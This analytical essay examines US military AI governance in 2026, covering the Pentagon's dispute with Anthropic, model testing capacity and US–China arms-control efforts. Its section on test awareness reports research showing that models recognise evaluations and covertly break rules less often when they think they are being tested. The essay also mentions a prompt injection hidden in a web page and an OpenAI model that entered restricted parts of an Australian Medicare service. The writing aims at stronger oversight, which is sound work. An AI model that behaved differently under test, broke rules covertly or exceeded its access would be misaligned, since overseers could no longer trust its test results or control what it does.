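By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new Directive 3000.09, and the 2023 version presumably still applied. The status of the governance policy and the testing methods is less clear. Officials only had to submit the methods for review by 3 October, and may keep some of them secret, so they could have met that deadline without publishing anything.

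The Pentagon kept expanding its autonomous forces in the meantime. On 30 September Hegseth announced a command to speed up the adoption of drones and other autonomous systems, which he hopes to establish in October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, where armies keep adapting their drones to each other's changes. The lesson is reasonable, but he announced the command before the public had seen the new rules for the weapons it will use. The command will also have a say in how strictly the Pentagon applies those rules, although its purpose is to spread autonomous weapons.

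A dispute with Anthropic, an American company, probably did more than foreign competition to shape NSPM-11. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said there was "absolutely no question" that the memorandum came from the dispute. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also saw the dispute's influence in it (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

### When a supplier sets the limits

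Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model that the government allowed on classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which would have removed both prohibitions.

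Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

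The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. A company cannot see the classified reasons for an operation, and voters cannot remove its managers. If a supplier can change or withdraw a model that soldiers depend on, a policy disagreement could cause a failure in combat. Trump made this a general rule in NSPM-11, telling agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or secretly alter an AI system they need, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

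On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a similar designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

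On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company said the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

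The government has a stronger case against supplier control than against contract terms that limit use. A supplier that can interfere with a model during an operation is a military danger whatever its motives. A term that forbids some uses from the start is easier to handle, because the government can read it and buy from someone else. Supply chain law lets the Pentagon go further and keep a product out of its contractors' work on Pentagon systems, which may discourage other companies from objecting to anything.

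Suppliers can be a useful check because they often know their models' weaknesses better than the customer does. But they also have products to sell and reputations to protect, and their limits can move, as Anthropic's earlier concessions show. The dispute also showed that one company can do little alone, since other suppliers took over most of Anthropic's classified work within months. According to Freedberg, the National Security Agency reportedly kept using one of Anthropic's models, which NSPM-11 allows with a waiver. A refusal would slow the government more if all the leading companies set the same condition, though the government could then reasonably complain that a few firms were making defence policy together.

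### Congress and its auditors

Congress has stronger powers than any supplier because it can write safeguards into law and fund the staff who carry them out. Hegseth could cut the testing office but not abolish it. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee weapons bought through the faster route, and whether to order the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel approved new provisions in the summer of 2026, but that approval did not make them law.

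Members of Congress also push for both caution and speed. The armed services committees have pressed the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI, and a member who wants to look tough on China gets more credit for demanding a new system than for funding its testers.

Auditors and inspectors general can see secret records and don't depend on the success of the projects they examine. But they usually can't order changes, and their findings tend to come late. GAO published its account of the testing office thirteen months after the cuts. Its survey of AI projects ran in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil existed.

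### Can testers keep up with a new model every month?

Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. That may be enough time to test them, depending mostly on how rare an error the testers are looking for.

If testers check a random sample of a model's answers and find no invented sources, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below three divided by the number of answers checked. They would need 300 clean answers to show a rate below 1 in 100, and 3,000 to show one below 1 in 1,000. If a person takes ten minutes to check each answer, the smaller test takes 50 hours and the larger one 500. Five people could finish the larger test in two and a half weeks, well within Hegseth's limit.

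Testing becomes difficult when an agency has many uses to check. The Pentagon had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. Giving each the larger test would take roughly 1,100 people a month. Most uses, such as shortening emails, don't need it because they can tolerate fairly frequent errors. Testers can also save time by giving the old and new models the same questions and letting software mark those with known answers. They could then concentrate on warnings, targets and agents that can change files.

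A month is too short for some tests. Staff may check everything a new tool produces in the first week and almost nothing by the sixth month, so a short trial would miss the automation bias that appears once they trust it. Only monitoring during real use would catch this, but staff in three of GAO's ten cases didn't know whether anyone would monitor the tool.

An agency can avoid some of this work by refusing unnecessary updates. An old model may serve analysts better than a slightly more capable one whose faults are unknown, particularly if they have learned where the old one goes wrong.

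### Models that suspect a test

A test of behaviour also assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen exploited this assumption by selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

A language model can recognize a test without anyone writing such software, because its training data includes a lot of writing about AI tests. It can pick up on clues such as an invented company name or a conveniently placed secret. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which models were given 1,000 records, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared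 with 92 percent for people. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models covertly broke rules less often when they believed they were in a test. A good result may therefore show only that the model can identify what its testers want to see.

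How much it matters to an agency that a model may suspect it is being tested depends on what the test measures. A good score in Persian translation is still good evidence of ability, because suspecting a test can't make a model translate better than it is able to. A poor score is less certain evidence, because the model could be holding back. Tests of restraint are affected most. If an agent leaves secret files alone in an obvious test, that is fairly weak evidence of what it will do with real files when it is struggling to finish a task.

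Testers can respond much as the diesel researchers did. They can build tests from real past work, or let a new model process live material for a while without anyone using its answers. Intelligence agencies have plenty of real material for this and can keep it secret. A model may still encounter an opportunity to misbehave that the tests didn't include, so an agency should also limit what an AI agent can read, send or delete, because these limits help even if the test results were misleading.

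### Does testing help a rival?

Those who want fewer tests point out that rivals may not wait. Testing also uses scarce engineers and computers, and an enemy would learn from a leaked report which weaknesses to attack. Frequent releases make delay look worse. A month of testing uses up about 4 percent of a model's time in service if the model lasts two years, but half if its maker replaces it after two months.

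Analysts can usually keep working with the old model while the new one is being tested, so the agency only goes without the new model's improvements. For most office work those improvements are small. They can be large in a war, or when a new model can find holes in government networks that enemies are already exploiting, and then an agency may be right to shorten the tests.

An untested system can also slow the agency down. Commanders who catch a tool inventing evidence may stop using it, even for tasks it does well. According to GAO, the Pentagon's plan for Responsible AI treats safety as a way to speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use tools they don't trust. An enemy who finds an untested weakness can do worse damage. For example, if nobody has checked whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a foreign web page, a hostile intelligence service has a strong reason to find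 out and keep the answer secret.

Test results could leak, which is a reason to classify them and let cleared inspectors read them. If an agency skips the tests, any weakness remains and others can still find it, but the agency won't know about it.

The harder problem is keeping an emergency exception from becoming permanent, as the NSA's warrantless surveillance nearly did. In NSPM-11, Trump limited the waivers that let agencies keep working with companies that break his policy. Each waiver can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. Similar limits could apply to Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the Pentagon's own tests. Officials could then respond to a real threat from a rival, but after a year they would have to show that the threat still justified skipping the test.

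## 2023 to 2026: agreements between rivals to hold back

An American testing rule does not slow China down, and officials who want to skip a test can always use that as an argument. The argument would be weaker if China had accepted the same rule and the United States could tell whether China was following it.

### Why two states might hold back when neither would alone

Suppose two rival states are each about to field a new military AI system. Each can test it fully or rush it into service. A state scores 4 for its best result and 1 for its worst.

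| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If state B tests, state A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both rush and get 2. A state that tests alone drops to 1, but an agreement to test could raise both to 3.

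Each state would still be tempted to break the agreement in secret. Suppose the agreement is meant to last ten years and each state scores points every year. If both comply, each gets 30 points in total. If one cheats by rushing from the start, and the other finds out after two years and starts rushing too, the cheater gets 24. If the cheating stays hidden for seven years, the cheater gets 34 and the honest state gets 13. With these scores, a state gains from cheating if it can hide it for more than five years.

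The two states need a rule clear enough for both to recognise a breach, and a good chance of detecting a breach early. They also need to expect the agreement's benefits to last. A government that thinks one side will win the AI race within two years has little reason to protect an agreement meant to last ten.

Some AI systems don't create this dilemma. An analyst's tool that invents sources mainly harms the agency that uses it, so a state should test its own tool even if its rival doesn't. In other cases, a state may prefer mutual restraint to being the only one that rushes. If rushing alone scored 2.5 instead of 4, each state would want to test as long as it expected the other to do the same, and reassurance might be enough to get both to test. This is probably true of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, since a country gains little by being the only one to let a machine make them.

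### Declarations and summits

The United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it. They promised to test military AI throughout its life, train staff to guard against automation bias, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. American officials said it covered weapons as well as software for collecting and combining intelligence. But it applies to military organisations, so it leaves out civilian services such as the CIA.

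China and Russia have not endorsed the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It also sets no minimum amount of testing, so nobody could show that the United States had broken it when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office in 2025.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a general call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and China and the United States declined.

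China stopped supporting the texts when they became more specific. The American refusal was probably due more to the change of president, since Hegseth had signed his memorandum on speed a month earlier. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to handicap themselves against their adversaries.

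The two main rivals, the United States and China, made the clearest promise in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can say what the rule requires, and neither is known to want anything it forbids.

The rule covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. NORAD's false alarms would not have broken it, because people still controlled the missiles. The Seoul blueprint went further by asking for human control over actions critical to informing that decision, which would include warnings and some intelligence reports. China did not endorse that text.

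In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, though, a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch, so the system was not fully automatic.

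### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed on a new round in Beijing in May 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place in September as part of trade consultations. Including it in those consultations may have made it easier to arrange, but trade officials do not decide how an intelligence agency tests its software.

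At a summit in Washington later that month, the two leaders set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two militaries were to sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis.

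Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. At the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

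The day after the summit, Bessent announced what sounded like a bigger agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same television interview. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require human involvement in choosing each target, while the second could let software choose the targets once a human had approved the operation. Bessent did not cite a written text that would settle which version was agreed.

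Even the stricter version sets no standard for how carefully the person must check. American commanders approved the strikes that hit the school in Minab, so the military could have said it was following the rule. Bessent also said the agreement was unrelated to competition between the two countries. That is probably true, because the agreement he described would not require either side to give up any system it is known to use.

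### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November, after a week of talks at the United Nations in Geneva, governments agreed to spend up to two years drawing up rules on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted binding rules within a year. The United States had proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda.

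The talks took place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which can adopt new rules only if all 128 parties agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says that more than 100 states had pushed for a new law but Russian objections blocked a mandate for a binding treaty. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without Russia, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would give none of the three any assurance that its main rivals were holding back.

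The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A model that summarises intercepted calls would almost certainly fall outside any rules the talks produce, and one that recommends targets to a person might too.

| Agreement | United States | China | Russia | Binding? | Does it cover intelligence analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | Military analysis only |
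| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only as part of military AI in general |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | Military AI, including what informs nuclear decisions |
| Biden and Xi's statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not involved | No | No |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Only as part of military AI in general |
| Trump and Xi's understanding, 2026 | Yes | Yes, according to Bessent | Not involved | No | No |
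| Geneva decision, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided | Almost certainly not |

None of these agreements sets a rule for how civilian intelligence services use AI in their analysis.

### Why secret software is hard to check

In the 1950s American analysts badly overestimated the number of Soviet bombers, even though the planes had tail numbers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is even harder to count, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

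A government might notice in satellite photographs that a rival is building an enormous data centre to train a new model. But running a finished model for a few hundred analysts takes far less equipment, which can fit in an ordinary government building. Even an inspector standing beside the servers could not see whether analysts use the model to correct spelling or to decide which warnings reach a minister. To find out, the inspector would have to read the analysts' secret work, and no agency would allow that.

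Agencies can try to find out by spying whether a rival is holding back. If Chinese hackers did break into the CIA's system for open-source analysis, they may have learned something about how the CIA uses its tools. But one stolen file doesn't show what the rest of an agency does. An agency that discovers a broken agreement by spying may also have to keep quiet to protect its source, and then its government can't confront the rival.

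Openness also has drawbacks. If an agency names the model it uses to read foreign websites, its rivals learn which model to test their hidden instructions on. In the race models described earlier, knowing more about a rival could sometimes make a race more dangerous.

### The missile inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem for missiles with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, a Russian factory town, to watch what left the missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Each accepted inspection because it wanted the other's missiles gone, and Soviet leaders particularly feared the American ones in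 West Germany.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they produced different neutron patterns. Inspectors could therefore identify a missile without opening it or learning how its warheads worked.

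An ideal inspection of an AI system would be as narrow as the missile inspections, showing that an agency had tested a model properly without revealing the results or the agency's work. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that anyone can do this yet. The missile inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat, but researchers have no comparable way to look inside a model and detect harmful behaviour in advance.

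AI models also differ greatly from missiles. A missile is large and has one purpose, and under the treaty a single SS-20 in the wrong place was a breach. An AI model may help with payroll and targeting on the same day, and staff can copy it to another building within minutes. Missiles changed over years, which gave diplomats time to write rules about them, but an inspector who approved an AI model in January might find that the agency had replaced it by March.

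The INF Treaty did not last, despite good inspections, which ended as scheduled in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile that American intelligence had detected. The United States could not persuade Russia to give up the missile, and after five years of argument it withdrew from the treaty.

### Steps that need less trust

Confidence-building measures are more realistic for now, because a state can take part without letting inspectors in. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written just before the Beijing summit, proposes that both countries test any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before using it. The tests would check whether it favours escalation, treats some countries differently, invents facts when it lacks information, or can be manipulated by hostile prompts. Neither side would have to share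 its code or secret data.

CSIS bases the proposal on its own tests, in which researchers gave models a foreign policy crisis and a choice of responses. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose it about as often. In a later study of nuclear crises, China's DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time. These models are old, and choosing from a list is not the same as advising a government. The results still suggest that both countries have reason to test their models for escalatory choices.

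Each side would mostly have to take the other's word that it had run the tests. But China's leading models are often free to download, so American researchers can test the same DeepSeek model that a Chinese unit starts with, even if they can't see how the unit later changes it, and they could send Beijing the results. An American intelligence agency might prefer to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. That makes sense for a model that processes news, but it would be reckless if Chinese generals might rely on the model to warn them of an attack.

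An incident channel would help if a system did something its owner had not intended, such as breaking into another country's network. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled. But a channel needs rules for its use, and as of 17 November neither government had said who would staff the new AI channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

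A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into restricted parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that Australia's government did not learn of it until September. If a friendly country waited three months, China might wait longer, unless American law required companies to tell their own government at once.

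Exchanging information about nuclear warning systems looks the most promising. Each side could tell the other whether AI helps to interpret its warning sensors, whether a separate sensor checks the result, and whether officers can see the original readings. Officers caught NORAD's false alarm in June 1980 partly by checking the original readings. The United States has already published this kind of information. Hart and Goldwater described the warning system's main parts and its failures in a public report in 1980, at a very tense point in the Cold War.

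Rivals have even watched for false alarms together. At the end of 1999, when engineers feared that the date change would make old computers malfunction, Russian officers joined Americans at a base in Colorado to monitor missile warnings. They shared sensor data but not the sensors' designs. The two governments later agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow but never opened it.

### Is it worth talking to China?

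Sceptics have good reasons to expect little cooperation from China. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, so calls on an AI hotline might also go unanswered. American auditors, journalists and members of Congress would probably expose some breaches by their own government, but China has no equivalent. The same promise by both governments could therefore restrain the United States more than China.

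The best reply is to choose promises that the United States should keep even if China breaks them. If China secretly lets unreliable software feed its nuclear warnings, the United States gains nothing by doing the same. An unanswered hotline also does very little harm, provided that American commanders don't count on it. This argument fails for systems that give a real advantage in battle. A country that gave one up while its rival kept it would be in the position of the honest state in the table, so before agreeing it would need much better evidence that its rival was complying than China now offers.

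According to former American officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), another reason for the talks is that they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight would be useful even if China broke every promise, and it could also correct exaggerated beliefs about Chinese progress. But Chinese officials can make the same calculation, so both sides have a reason to try to learn more than they share. Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

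Others suspect that Beijing will use safety talks to win concessions on advanced chips. The record for 2026 doesn't support this so far. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips were still one of the main disputes between them.

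The wider state of arms control favours the sceptics. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin as saying that the text had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. If the three governments can't agree to start negotiating over missiles, which they know how to count, they are unlikely to accept inspections of their intelligence software soon.
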